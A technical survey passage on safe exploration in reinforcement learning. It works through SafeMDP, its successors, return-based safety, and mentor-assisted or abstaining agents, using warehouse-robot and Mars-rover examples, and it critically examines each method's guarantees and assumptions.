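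*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) describes a learner of this kind called SafeMDP. It starts from a few states that the engineers know to be safe and extends this set step by step.

### Replacing the damage signal with a measurement

SafeMDP needs some warning before damage occurs. Each state s has a safety value r(s) that the robot can measure, and the robot must stay in states where r(s) is at least a threshold h. For the warehouse robot, r could be the grip of the floor. A grip reading far above h is strong evidence that the spot is safe and some evidence that the floor a metre away is too, whereas a fast turn without damage is only weak evidence that the next one will go well.

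The learner knows where every action leads, and an action taken in a given state always has the same result. It doesn't know r, but it can measure it with some noise. The engineers give it an initial safe set S₀, a group of safe states that the robot can travel between without leaving the group. A single state where the robot can wait is enough. If safety also depends on the action, Turchetta and colleagues insert an extra state for each action so that the method covers state-action pairs.

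To say anything about places the robot has not visited, the learner has to assume that r changes gradually. The Lipschitz constant L limits how fast:

|r(s) − r(s′)| ≤ L × d(s, s′),

where d is the distance between the two states. If l(s′) is a lower bound on the safety value of a certified state s′, then r(s) is at least l(s′) − L × d(s, s′). The learner can therefore treat s as safe if this number is at least h.

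### Certifying an aisle metre by metre

Suppose the robot stands at cell 0 of an aisle divided into one-metre cells. It needs a grip of at least 0.30, and the engineers know that grip changes by at most 0.05 per metre. The first reading is 0.50, accurate to within 0.04, so the grip at cell 0 is at least 0.46. Three metres away, the grip is still at least 0.31, so the next three cells are safe.

| Cell measured | Estimated grip | Lower bound | Distance covered, (lower bound − 0.30)/0.05 | Newly certified |
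|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 ± 0.04 | 0.46 | 3.2 m | Cells 1, 2 and 3 |
| 3 | 0.42 ± 0.04 | 0.38 | 1.6 m | Cell 4 |
| 4 | 0.38 ± 0.04 | 0.34 | 0.8 m | None |
| 4, after more readings | 0.38 ± 0.02 | 0.36 | 1.2 m | Cell 5 |
| 5, after many readings | 0.34 ± 0.005 | 0.335 | 0.7 m | None |

The steps get shorter as the grip approaches the threshold. At cell 4 the robot has to take more readings before it can go further, and at cell 5 more readings no longer help. If the grip there is 0.34, even a perfect measurement guarantees only 0.29 at cell 6. The true grip at cell 6 might be 0.33, which is safe, but the robot cannot prove it from cell 5 or any earlier cell.

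### Choosing where to measure

SafeMDP gets its uncertainties from a Gaussian process, a statistical model in which the values at nearby states are correlated, so a reading at one state also reduces the uncertainty at its neighbors. For example, suppose the values initially have a standard deviation of 1 and the sensor noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. One reading lowers the standard deviation to about 0.1 at the measured state and to about 0.33 at a state whose value has a 0.95 correlation with the value there.

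The confidence interval for each state after t readings is

estimate ± √β_t × standard deviation,

where β_t sets how cautious the learner is. The learner keeps the best lower and upper bounds it has had so far, so a state that it has certified never loses its certificate.

To choose where to take its next reading, SafeMDP looks for expanders, which are certified states where a reading as high as the upper bound would certify at least one new state. It follows the shortest route through certified states to the expander with the widest interval and takes a reading there. It stops when no expanders remain or when all their intervals are at most ε wide, where ε is a precision the engineers choose.

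The robot may enter a new state only if the floor there is safe and the robot can reach it from the certified region and return through states that meet the threshold. Suppose a door at cell 3 leads to a cold store and opens only from the aisle, and the way out of the cold store crosses a floor of unknown grip. SafeMDP keeps the robot out until it has certified a way back, even if the floor just behind the door has good grip. This requirement is stricter than the definition of a safe pair used so far, because a robot that parked in the cold store forever would suffer no damage.

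### What the theorem guarantees

Let R_ε be the region that a learner could certify by repeating these steps if it knew the safety value of every certified state to within ε, and let R₀ be the same region for perfect measurements. In the aisle, R₀ consists of cells 0 to 5. Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the robot never enters a state below the threshold, and that after at most t\* readings the certified region contains all of R_ε and nothing outside R₀. Here t\* is the smallest whole number for which

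t\* / (β_{t\*} × γ_{t\*}) ≥ C × |R₀| / ε².

In this formula, |R₀| is the number of states in R₀, and C = 8/ln(1 + 1/σ²), where σ is a limit on the noise in a reading. The term γ_t is the most information t readings can give about r, and is smaller for smoother functions. The theorem also sets the width of the intervals at β_t = 2B + 300 γ_t ln³(t/δ), where B is a known limit on how irregular r can be.

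The proof that the robot stays safe takes one line. If the intervals are correct, every newly certified state s has some certified neighbour s′ with

h ≤ l(s′) − L × d(s, s′) ≤ r(s′) − L × d(s, s′) ≤ r(s).

The proof that exploration finishes is a counting argument. The certified region can grow at most |R₀| times. If it stops growing for a while, the robot keeps measuring expanders, and after enough readings all their intervals are at most ε wide. Any state in R_ε still missing from the region would then be certifiable from one of its neighbours, so the region either grows or already contains R_ε.

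Engineers who don't know |R₀| can replace it with the total number of states and compute t\* before the robot moves. SafeMDP also has a stopping rule, so it certifies its list of safe states, which the barrier algorithm cannot do. SafeMDP doesn't need p_min because its actions have deterministic outcomes, but it does need S₀, L and B.

The bound is far too large to use. For the aisle with σ = 0.04, ε = 0.02 and δ = 5%, t\* is about 130 billion readings for six cells, even if B is negligible and γ_t is only 1.

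### A simulated rover on Mars

Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on a height map of a 120-by-70-metre area of Mars, divided into one-metre squares. The simulated rover could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees. The researchers set the threshold at 25 degrees, a climb of about 47 centimetres per square. The area included a hill too steep to climb and a crater that the rover could enter but not leave.

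In 525 iterations, SafeMDP explored over 80% of the area that the rover could safely reach, without attempting an unsafe move. So few readings are enough for a map of 8,400 squares only because each one also gives information about the ground nearby.

In the comparisons, the rover stayed safe without the expanders but explored only a small part of the area. Without the return check, it soon reached a place with no safe path to its next target. A version that checked for a way back but ignored the slopes drove over the edge of the crater and eventually attempted an unsafe move, as did a rover that moved at random.

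But the successful run does not test the theorem. The researchers fixed β at 2, so the intervals extended about 1.4 standard deviations either side of the estimate. If the model is right, the true value lies below such an interval about 8% of the time. The theorem's formula would have required about 490 standard deviations by the last iteration, even with γ_t = 1. The researchers also certified moves directly from the Gaussian process and used L only to find expanders. They had to tune the model to get both safety and good coverage, which a rover on unknown ground could not do by trial and error.

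### Faster calculations and a smaller bound

The computing time for a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of readings. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, replace the Gaussian process with a weighted average of the readings taken within a distance λ of each state. Their algorithm, CoLSafe-MDP, keeps a few running totals for each state, so the update time does not depend on the number of earlier readings.

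They still assume that the learner knows L and where every action leads, and that it has a correct initial safe set. The noise must average zero and have a known scale σ, with extreme errors no more common than in a normal distribution. They don't need the limit B. Under these assumptions, they prove that the robot stays in safe states throughout with probability at least 1 − δ.

Averaging introduces an error that more readings cannot remove. A reading from λ metres away can differ from the local value by as much as Lλ, so the engineers have to choose a target error β̄ larger than Lλ. Exploration ends when the interval for every certified state is at most 2β̄ wide. The bound on the number of moves this takes is

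t\* ≤ D × S × N.

D is the length of the longest trip the robot may have to make between two certified states, S is the number of states, and N is the number of nearby readings needed to bring the error at a state down to β̄. N is the smallest number from which

Lλ + (σ√(1 + N) / (χN)) × √(2 ln(2S√(1 + N)/δ)) ≤ β̄

holds, where χ is the smallest weight the average gives to any reading within λ.

One of their experiments uses a 20 by 20 grid with L = 0.08, λ = 1, σ = 0.04, δ = 5% and equal weights, so χ = 1. For β̄ = 0.1, N is 97. If the robot can cross the whole grid freely, D is 38, and the bound is 38 × 400 × 97, or about 1.5 million moves. Murali and colleagues note that real runs should need fewer moves, because each reading also gives information about neighbouring cells.

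The proof of this bound has a gap because it assumes that the robot always heads for a state whose interval is still too wide. The algorithm instead sends the robot first to expanders, which here are certified states next to a state that might be safe, even when their intervals are already narrow. In the aisle, cell 5 could remain an expander forever, because the learner can neither certify cell 6 nor rule it out. The robot might then keep measuring cell 5 and never visit a certified dead end behind its starting point, so exploration would never end. The bound holds if the robot heads for expanders with intervals wider than 2β̄ and, when there are none, for the certified state with the widest interval.

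On a 40 by 40 grid of Mars terrain, the new method took 0.79 seconds of computing time to explore, compared with 10.73 for an earlier method based on Gaussian processes. The second phase, in which the robot collects rewards inside the certified region, took 35 seconds instead of 76. The new method never broke the safety limit, while the earlier one broke it once.

Murali and colleagues also report that their method certified nearly three times as many safe states, 1,979 against 674. The larger figure cannot be a count of cells, because the grid has only 1,600 and a sixth of them are unsafe.

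CoLSafe-MDP saves computing time, but the paper acknowledges that it expands its region more cautiously and needs more iterations. For a real robot, driving to a spot and measuring it may take much longer than the calculation, so a method that computes more slowly but needs fewer readings could still finish sooner.

### When the robot does not know where its actions lead

Both methods assume a complete map of the robot's movements. *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues, 2019) drops this assumption and needs no separate safety value. It defines a state as safe if the robot can be certain of returning from it to the initial safe set. The smoothness assumption now applies to the movements. Similar actions in similar states must lead to similar places, and the engineers must know two constants, L_s for states and L_a for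 actions, that determine how similar those places must be.

Suppose the command "drive two metres" takes the robot from the 10-metre mark to the 12-metre mark, and L_s is 1.5. The same command given at the 11-metre mark must then end within 1.5 metres of the 12-metre mark, between 10.5 and 13.5. If that whole stretch is safe, the command is safe there too. With several recorded moves, the learner can narrow the range by keeping only the end points consistent with all of them.

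This guarantee holds with certainty, because there is no noise and each action always has the same result. Bıyık and colleagues do not prove a limit on the number of moves, but one is easy to find for a finite MDP. One trial reveals everything about a state-action pair, so the learner needs at most SA uncertain moves, where A is the number of actions. It makes at most S − 1 familiar moves before each one, so the total is at most S²A, or 100,000 moves with 100 states and 10 actions.

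The method was tested in two simulated environments where a robot moves along a line. In one, increasingly deep mud shortens the robot's jumps until it can no longer move. A robot that jumped at random got stuck after a few actions, while the safe learner could observe its jumps getting shorter. In the other environment, the ground becomes too steep for the robot to climb back. None of the methods tested there found the whole safe region within 600 actions.

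### When movements are partly random

*Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to robots that may skid. The learner is given the probability of each possible result of a move, but it still has to learn the safety values with a Gaussian process.

Suppose a robot has certified cells 0 to 3 as safe, but may skid one cell further than commanded. It can safely aim for cell 2 from cell 1, because it would slide no further than cell 3. It must not aim for cell 3 from cell 2, because it could slide into cell 4, which is uncertified. Shinde and colleagues allow a move only if every possible landing place meets the safety threshold and has a way back that further skids cannot block. These checks, like the graph search for safe pairs, depend only on which outcomes are possible. The guarantee fails if the model leaves out a possible skid, even a very rare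 one.

They ran 80 trials in eight simulated environments where a move had its intended result only 35% of the time. Their method reached the goal in all 80 without breaking the safety limit. A comparison method that planned as if every move succeeded broke the limit in 65% of trials. By the rule of three, 80 trials without a violation are still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 4%.

Shinde and colleagues developed a version for continuous positions that drops the guarantee of a way back. It broke the safety limit in 6.8% of runs, versus 49.8% for the comparison method, and they attribute most of its failures to poor settings of the Gaussian process.

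Other work from 2026 on continuous systems limits expected cost instead of certifying individual states. Vignola and colleagues bound the number of episodes needed to find a policy nearly as good as the best one reachable through a continuous series of safe policies. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026), the agent switches to a cautious policy whenever the forecast cost reaches the limit. On a physical model race car, it earned roughly twice the cautious policy's reward while keeping within the limit. Both groups leave safety in each state to future work.

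### What remains outside the certified region

When SafeMDP stops, an action outside its final list may be unsafe. It may also lead to good floor beyond ice that the robot cannot cross, or it may be harmless but something the learner could not prove safe, like driving to cell 6.

The learner cannot distinguish these cases using only the slope limit and its readings. If we raise every true safety value below the threshold to exactly the threshold, the new values still change by at most L per metre. They also match the true values everywhere the robot has been, because it has visited only safe states. The readings are therefore equally consistent with a warehouse in which every state is safe, so a learner that never enters an unsafe state cannot certify any state as unsafe this way.

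This may not matter much to the engineers, who can ban everything outside the region, though they then lose an unknown amount of useful floor. In the aisle, lowering L from 0.05 to 0.03 would certify cell 6, since the lower bound at cell 5 is 0.335 and 0.335 − 0.03 = 0.305. But the engineers can use the smaller value only if they know it is correct.

### If the assumptions are wrong

Suppose the engineers include a cell with an oil spill in the initial safe set. Its grip is 0.20, but SafeMDP assumes that it is at least 0.30 and may send the robot there straight away. A reading of 0.20 ± 0.04 would contradict the assumption. The published algorithm has no step to handle this, though one that stops the robot would be easy to add. The mistake should not lead SafeMDP to certify other unsafe cells, because an assumed lower bound of exactly 0.30 is not enough to certify any neighbouring cell.

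An L that is too small is more dangerous. Suppose grip falls by 0.05 per metre along an aisle, starting from 0.50, but the engineers assume a limit of 0.02. The first lower bound of 0.46 now certifies the next eight cells, and the last four have grips between 0.25 and 0.10. The readings would contradict the assumed limit by cell 3, where the grip is at most 0.39. It has fallen by at least 0.07 over three metres, and the limit allows only 0.06. But SafeMDP does not check for this and never withdraws a certificate, so the robot can carry on into cell 5.

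Checking would help in this aisle because the grip falls steadily, but it would not help if the floor were level for four metres and then became icy. As with p_min, a valid L always exists for a finite set of states. Readings can show that the chosen value is wrong, but they cannot confirm that it is right for floor the robot has not visited. If the engineers choose a very large L to be safe, the robot may never leave its starting point. For example, with a limit of 0.2 per metre, the first reading would not certify even cell 1.

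In a Gaussian process, the lengthscale, which sets how far correlations extend, plays a similar role. Shinde and colleagues warn that too large a lengthscale can lead to unsafe actions.

Some dangers have no gradual warning signs. The floor of a loading dock is level up to the edge, so measuring its height does not reveal the drop. If the only valid L is the full height of the drop per cell, the learner can't certify any cell next to the ones it knows. Turchetta and colleagues use discontinuous safety values as their example of a case where a learner can't keep every visited state safe without prior knowledge.

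The fast turn is another such case if nothing about the axle changes before it snaps. A strain gauge might provide a warning, if strain predicts the break. Without a gauge, the engineers could try using the failure rate as the safety value. No finite number of trials is enough if they tolerate no failures. If they tolerate one failure in 500 turns, the rule of three requires about 1,500 turns without a failure at one corner. The learner can then draw conclusions about the next corner only if failure rates change slowly between corners. A turn that fails once in 1,000 uses is within this tolerance, but it would break the axle 1.5 times on average during those 1,500 trials.

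## When a mistake cannot be undone

Those 1,500 trials are possible only because someone can replace the axle. If the robot could not be repaired or replaced, the first damage would end the run.

If damage destroys the robot, a learner that flags actions only after they cause damage can find at most one unsafe action. Knowing a minimum failure rate for unsafe actions does not help much either. An action that fails 1% of the time has a 95% chance of destroying the robot within the 299 uses that certification would require. The test detects an unsafe action only when that action does damage, so increasing the chance of detection also increases the chance of losing the robot.

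### Two doors and one life

The problem remains even if damage is not rare. Suppose the robot faces two closed doors, one leading to the dock and the other to an open lift shaft, and doesn't know which is which. Trying either door would identify both, so the robot would need only one sample if it could test a door without risking damage.

With one life, the robot can try a door or wait for as long as it likes. The engineers want it to name the unsafe door with at most a probability δ of error, whichever door that is. Let r be the probability that it ever tries a door. If it never does, it sees the same thing in both possible warehouses, so its chances of naming the right door in each add up to at most 1. If it does try one, assume that it always answers correctly, even from the bottom of the shaft. Its chances of being right in the two warehouses then add up to at most

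(1 − r) + 2r = 1 + r.

The engineers require a total of at least 2(1 − δ), so r must be at least 1 − 2δ. In at least one of the two warehouses, the first door the robot tries is the wrong one with probability at least r/2. For δ = 5%, the robot therefore has at least a 45% chance of falling down the shaft in that warehouse.

"Heaven or Hell" makes the same point about rewards. Plaut and colleagues group approaches to this problem by whether they assume that the learner can recover from every error, has prior knowledge, or can ask for help.

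### Keeping a way home

Prior knowledge can take the form of a belief, which is a probability distribution over the environments the robot might be in. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, use a belief to define safety as the ability to return. The robot leaves home on an exploration policy. At a random time the engineers recall it, and it switches to a return policy. The exploration policy is safe at level c if some return policy satisfies

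average over the belief of P(the robot gets home after the recall) ≥ c.

Damage counts only if it stops the robot from getting home. Moldovan and Abbeel allow c to be below 1 because most real trips carry a tiny risk of a breakdown.

The robot must use the same return policy for every MDP that its belief allows. Suppose a hatch drops it into a cellar with two exits, one leading home and the other into a pit, and its belief gives each exit an equal probability of leading home. A way home certainly exists, but the robot has only an even chance of taking it.

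Planning with average probabilities would also be a mistake. Suppose a door on the way home either always opens or never opens, with equal probability. In the averaged model it opens on half of all attempts, so a robot that keeps trying gets home with probability one. In reality, it has a 50% chance of being stuck forever.

Once the engineers accept some risk, they can no longer classify a single action as safe or unsafe on its own. Suppose a bridge gives way on 2% of crossings, and a trip must avoid a collapse with probability at least 0.8. A trip with 11 crossings is acceptable, because 0.98^11 is just above 0.8, but a trip with 12 is not. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore classify policies as safe or unsafe, not state-action pairs. Classifying pairs has worked so far because the definition of safety allowed no damage at all.

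### Why the exact problem is hard

Moldovan and Abbeel prove that this kind of safety is NP-hard to decide, so no fast general method is known. Their proof turns the logic puzzle 3SAT into the problem of whether a robot can get home. The puzzle is whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a set, where each clause has a form such as "A or B or not C". In the matching building, the robot must get through one of three doors for each clause, and a door opens only if its part of the clause is true. Under the robot's belief, every choice of values is equally likely, so the robot has some chance of getting home exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

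The theorem concerns whether any safe policy exists. But in the construction used to prove it, the robot can wait at home, which is always safe, so a safe policy always exists. The proof does work for checking whether a given policy is safe, or for deciding whether a safe policy exists when the robot has to leave home.

Their algorithm avoids the hard problem by using a lower bound on the chance of return. It plans in the averaged model but subtracts a penalty whenever the robot relies on an uncertain move. If a move either always works or never works, and the belief gives it probability q of working, the penalty is 2q(1 − q). Suppose the way home depends on one such move with q = 0.8. Each attempt costs 0.32, and a robot that fails can try again, so the bound v satisfies

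v = 0.8 − 0.32 + 0.2v,

which gives v = 0.6. The true chance is 0.8, so the algorithm doubles the risk from 20% to 40%. Moldovan and Abbeel report the same factor of two in their grid worlds. The error is on the cautious side, so the robot may turn down acceptable trips but doesn't accept unacceptable ones.

The planner first finds the return policy with the best bound from each state. It then finds the best exploration policy that keeps the overall bound at c or higher. Both steps are standard optimization problems, and the planner repeats them after every move.

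### A rover that avoids craters

Moldovan and Abbeel tested the method on a simulated rover in a 2-by-1-kilometre area of Mars. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees, so it could easily enter a crater it could not leave. Each run lasted 15,000 steps. They scored exploration by the reduction in entropy, a measure of uncertainty about the terrain.

| Required chance of return | Reduction in entropy | Planning time per step |
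|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 seconds |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 seconds |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 seconds |
| No requirement | 3,214 | 1.6 seconds |

The unrestricted rover learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. A rover that required a 0.98 chance of return, but calculated that chance from the averaged model, did just as badly. Turchetta and colleagues say SafeMDP's return check gives similar guarantees with less computation.

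The required chance of returning home limits the risk of each plan, but not of the whole expedition. The published algorithm treats the robot's current position as its new home at every step, so each new plan can carry the full permitted risk again. If 35 moves in a row each carried a 2% risk of no return, the robot would have only about a 49% chance of getting back to its original base.

### Why an agent that must become optimal tries everything

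A robot can use a belief to refuse an action it has never tried. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) show in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that an agent cannot keep refusing such actions if it is guaranteed to become optimal in every environment of a broad enough class.

The class contains every environment whose probabilities a computer can calculate, including those that respond to the agent's whole history. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the value of a policy is a weighted average of future rewards, so a value of 1 means maximum reward forever. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment in the class, the gap between its value and the best value available from its current situation almost surely goes to zero. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes an agent, Inq, that achieves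 this if it looks only a bounded distance ahead.

This standard is lenient. Even a robot at the bottom of the lift shaft meets it, because nothing it could do from there would be any better. But the standard still forces the robot to take every risk repeatedly.

Suppose each pull of a lever has a 1% chance of destroying the robot and never does any good. The robot pulls it 10 times and then never again. The class also contains an environment that is identical until the 11th pull, after which it gives the maximum reward forever. The robot observes the same things in both environments, so it stops after 10 pulls in the second one too. Its value there stays below 1, although one more pull would have raised it to 1, which contradicts the guarantee. The same argument applies after any number of pulls, so the robot must keep returning to the lever, and its chance of surviving 459 pulls is below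 1%.

The argument relies on Cohen and colleagues' No Heaven Assumption, that the agent's value in the true environment doesn't approach 1. Otherwise the robot might already have nearly the maximum reward and no reason to look for more. Under this assumption, they prove that for a strongly asymptotically optimal agent, any given event almost surely either happens or becomes inaccessible.

An event stays accessible if the agent infinitely often encounters a recognizable kind of situation in which some computable policy would, with at least a fixed probability, cause the event within a fixed number of steps. The minimum probability matters because, if the lever's risk started at one half and halved with each pull, the robot would have about a 29% chance of surviving infinitely many pulls. Cohen and colleagues prove a similar theorem for agents that are optimal only on average over time, but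 it covers only situations that make up a positive share of all steps.

If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its ability before it could no longer reach any form of destruction. Their interpretation does not follow from the theorem. For example, a railing around the lift shaft also makes the fall inaccessible, but the robot can still do its job. They acknowledge that an event may become inaccessible for reasons that have little to do with incapacity.

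Giving up the guarantee lets an agent stop exploring. In one example, a button always pays 0.5. A second button pays 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, but the agent thinks there is a 50% chance it will never pay. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second button at the start is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for ignoring it. If the agent tries the second button at step 100 and gets nothing, it becomes 99% sure the button will never pay. Another try is then worth at most about 0.455, so the agent leaves the button alone, even though it might start paying at step 200.

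### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues also propose an agent, Mentee, that leaves exploration to a mentor. The more Mentee expects to learn from watching the mentor act, the more likely it is to hand over control. When it keeps control, it follows the policy that looks best under its belief. Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of handing over goes to zero and that Mentee's value ends up at least as high as the mentor's. The proof requires that the belief include the true environment and the mentor's true policy, and that the agent look only a bounded distance ahead.

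Mentee's exploration is as safe as its mentor, but when Mentee acts on its own it can still drive into the shaft if it mistakes the shaft for a corridor. In 20 simulated runs on a small grid with permanent traps, Mentee handed over control on about 7% of steps and earned more reward than its mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents. However, the mentor knew where the traps were, and the other three agents had no mentor.

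In a finite MDP, an agent could ask a mentor once in each state and then copy the answers. The problem is harder if the agent never sees the same situation twice. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies this case. At each of T steps, the agent observes a situation and either acts or asks the mentor for help. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run is the product of these probabilities for the actions taken. The agent never observes the probabilities and learns only from the mentor's answers.

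The agent's chance of getting through the run has to be almost as high as the mentor's. As the planned run gets longer, the difference between the two chances should go to zero, and so should the share of steps on which the agent asks for help.

### Advice that carries over

To use an answer more than once, the agent needs some link between situations. Plaut and colleagues assume local generalization:

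|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L × distance between x and x′,

where π(x) is the mentor's action in situation x and μ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe. Suppose the situation is the weight of the robot's load and L is 0.001 per kilogram. The mentor's advice for 40 kilograms is then at most 0.002 worse for 42 kilograms than the mentor's own choice there.

Some assumption of this kind is necessary. If every departure from the mentor's choice were fatal, the agent would have to avoid every mistake, and Plaut and colleagues prove that no agent can do this in general without asking the mentor all the time.

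Local generalization is not enough either. Plaut and colleagues divide the range of situations into many small sections and pick at random which action is right in each, so advice about one section gives no information about the others. A wrong action causes only a very small loss, because the sections are narrow, but the losses add up.

For example, suppose a run has a million steps, 20,000 sections and 1,000 requests for help, with situations spread evenly between 0 and 1 and L = 1. At least 95% of the sections never receive advice. The agent guesses wrong in about half of these, so it takes about 475,000 wrong actions, each with an average risk of 1 in 80,000. Its chance of getting through the run is about 0.3%, while the mentor's is 100%. In general, if the share of steps on which the agent asks for help goes to zero, the worst-case difference between the mentor's chance and the agent's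 goes to 1.

We can avoid this problem by assuming that the mentor follows a fairly simple policy from a known class, such as "turn slowly above a certain weight". This works if the class has a finite VC dimension, a standard measure of how varied its policies are, and the situations are not too concentrated in one place. If the class is simple by a stricter measure, the condition on the situations is unnecessary.

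### How many requests are enough

The agent runs an ordinary learning algorithm that predicts the mentor's action. Before following a prediction, it looks for the most similar past situation in which the mentor chose that action. If that situation is further away than a threshold ε, the agent asks the mentor what to do. To improve its predictions, it also asks at random times.

Suppose n numbers describe each situation. In the 2025 paper on irreversible dynamics, Plaut and colleagues set ε to T^(−1/(n+1)). The calculation for a million steps and n = 1 shows how the parts fit together, ignoring constants and logarithms:

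- The agent makes about 31,600 random requests and about 1,000 because a situation is unfamiliar.
- It still makes about 32 mistakes.
- The threshold is 0.001, so each mistake adds at most 0.001 × L to the risk of catastrophe.
- The total added risk is at most about 0.032 × L.

A longer run brings more mistakes, but the threshold shrinks faster than their number grows, so the total risk falls.

The 2025 paper also extends the result to MDPs with irreversible transitions, where the agent has to earn rewards as well as avoid harm. The extension works because an agent that rarely makes a consequential mistake mostly stays on the path the mentor would have taken. If the total added risk is at most R for every problem that satisfies the assumptions, then the agent's expected reward over T steps is at most (T + 1) × R below the mentor's. Both start from the same state and follow their own paths,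 so an agent that falls down the shaft at the first step loses nearly all the reward, even though it could still count as asymptotically optimal.

The average loss per step and the share of steps with requests both fall roughly as T^(−1/(2n+2)), which is very slow when situations are complicated.

| Numbers describing a situation | Share of steps with requests in a run of 1 million steps | Run length for a 10% share |
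|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10,000 steps |
| 2 | 10% | 1 million steps |
| 5 | 32% | 1 trillion steps |
| 20 | 72% | 10^42 steps |

Unlike SafeMDP, the agent doesn't need to know L, but engineers need it to calculate a numerical value for the guarantee. The agent must also measure similarity perfectly. Plaut and colleagues compare this to perfect detection of unfamiliar inputs, which remains an open problem.

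Asking for help protects the agent without identifying the unsafe actions. The agent learns what the mentor does, but the mentor may avoid an action because it is dangerous, because it is slow or because of personal preference. If the mentor is careless, the agent may be equally careless and still meet the guarantee.

### Doing nothing when in doubt

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) replaces the mentor with the option of doing nothing. In each situation, the agent either abstains, which earns 0, or follows an existing policy, which earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The policy is known to be beneficial in one familiar situation, and its reward changes by at most L per unit of distance from that situation. The expected loss at distance m is therefore at most L × m.

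The agent always abstains at distances much beyond ln T. At shorter distances, it divides the situations into small cells and follows the policy in each until the average reward shows that the cell is harmful. Finitely many trials can again certify harm, because the expected loss from any one trial is limited. For a million steps, ln T is about 14, so this loss is at most about 14 × L. The number of trials needed for a clearly harmful cell grows with ln T and shrinks with the square of the cell's average loss, after a small allowance for variation within the cell. The agent may never determine whether cells with an average loss close to zero are harmful, but mistakes there lose little reward.

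Liaw and Plaut prove that the average shortfall per step goes to zero for any fixed distribution of independent situations. They also prove that caution is necessary. If very unfamiliar situations are common enough that the average distance is infinite, an agent that always follows the policy at the first step can have an infinite expected loss. But if every situation is at distance T, no agent can guarantee that its average shortfall goes to zero, because there is no situation in which it can learn safely.

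Liaw and Plaut's model has no equivalent of the lift shaft. They note that any fixed loss becomes small in a long enough run, so no error in their model is irreparable in every case. They suggest studying MDPs with inescapable traps instead, where the robot with two doors would still have to guess.
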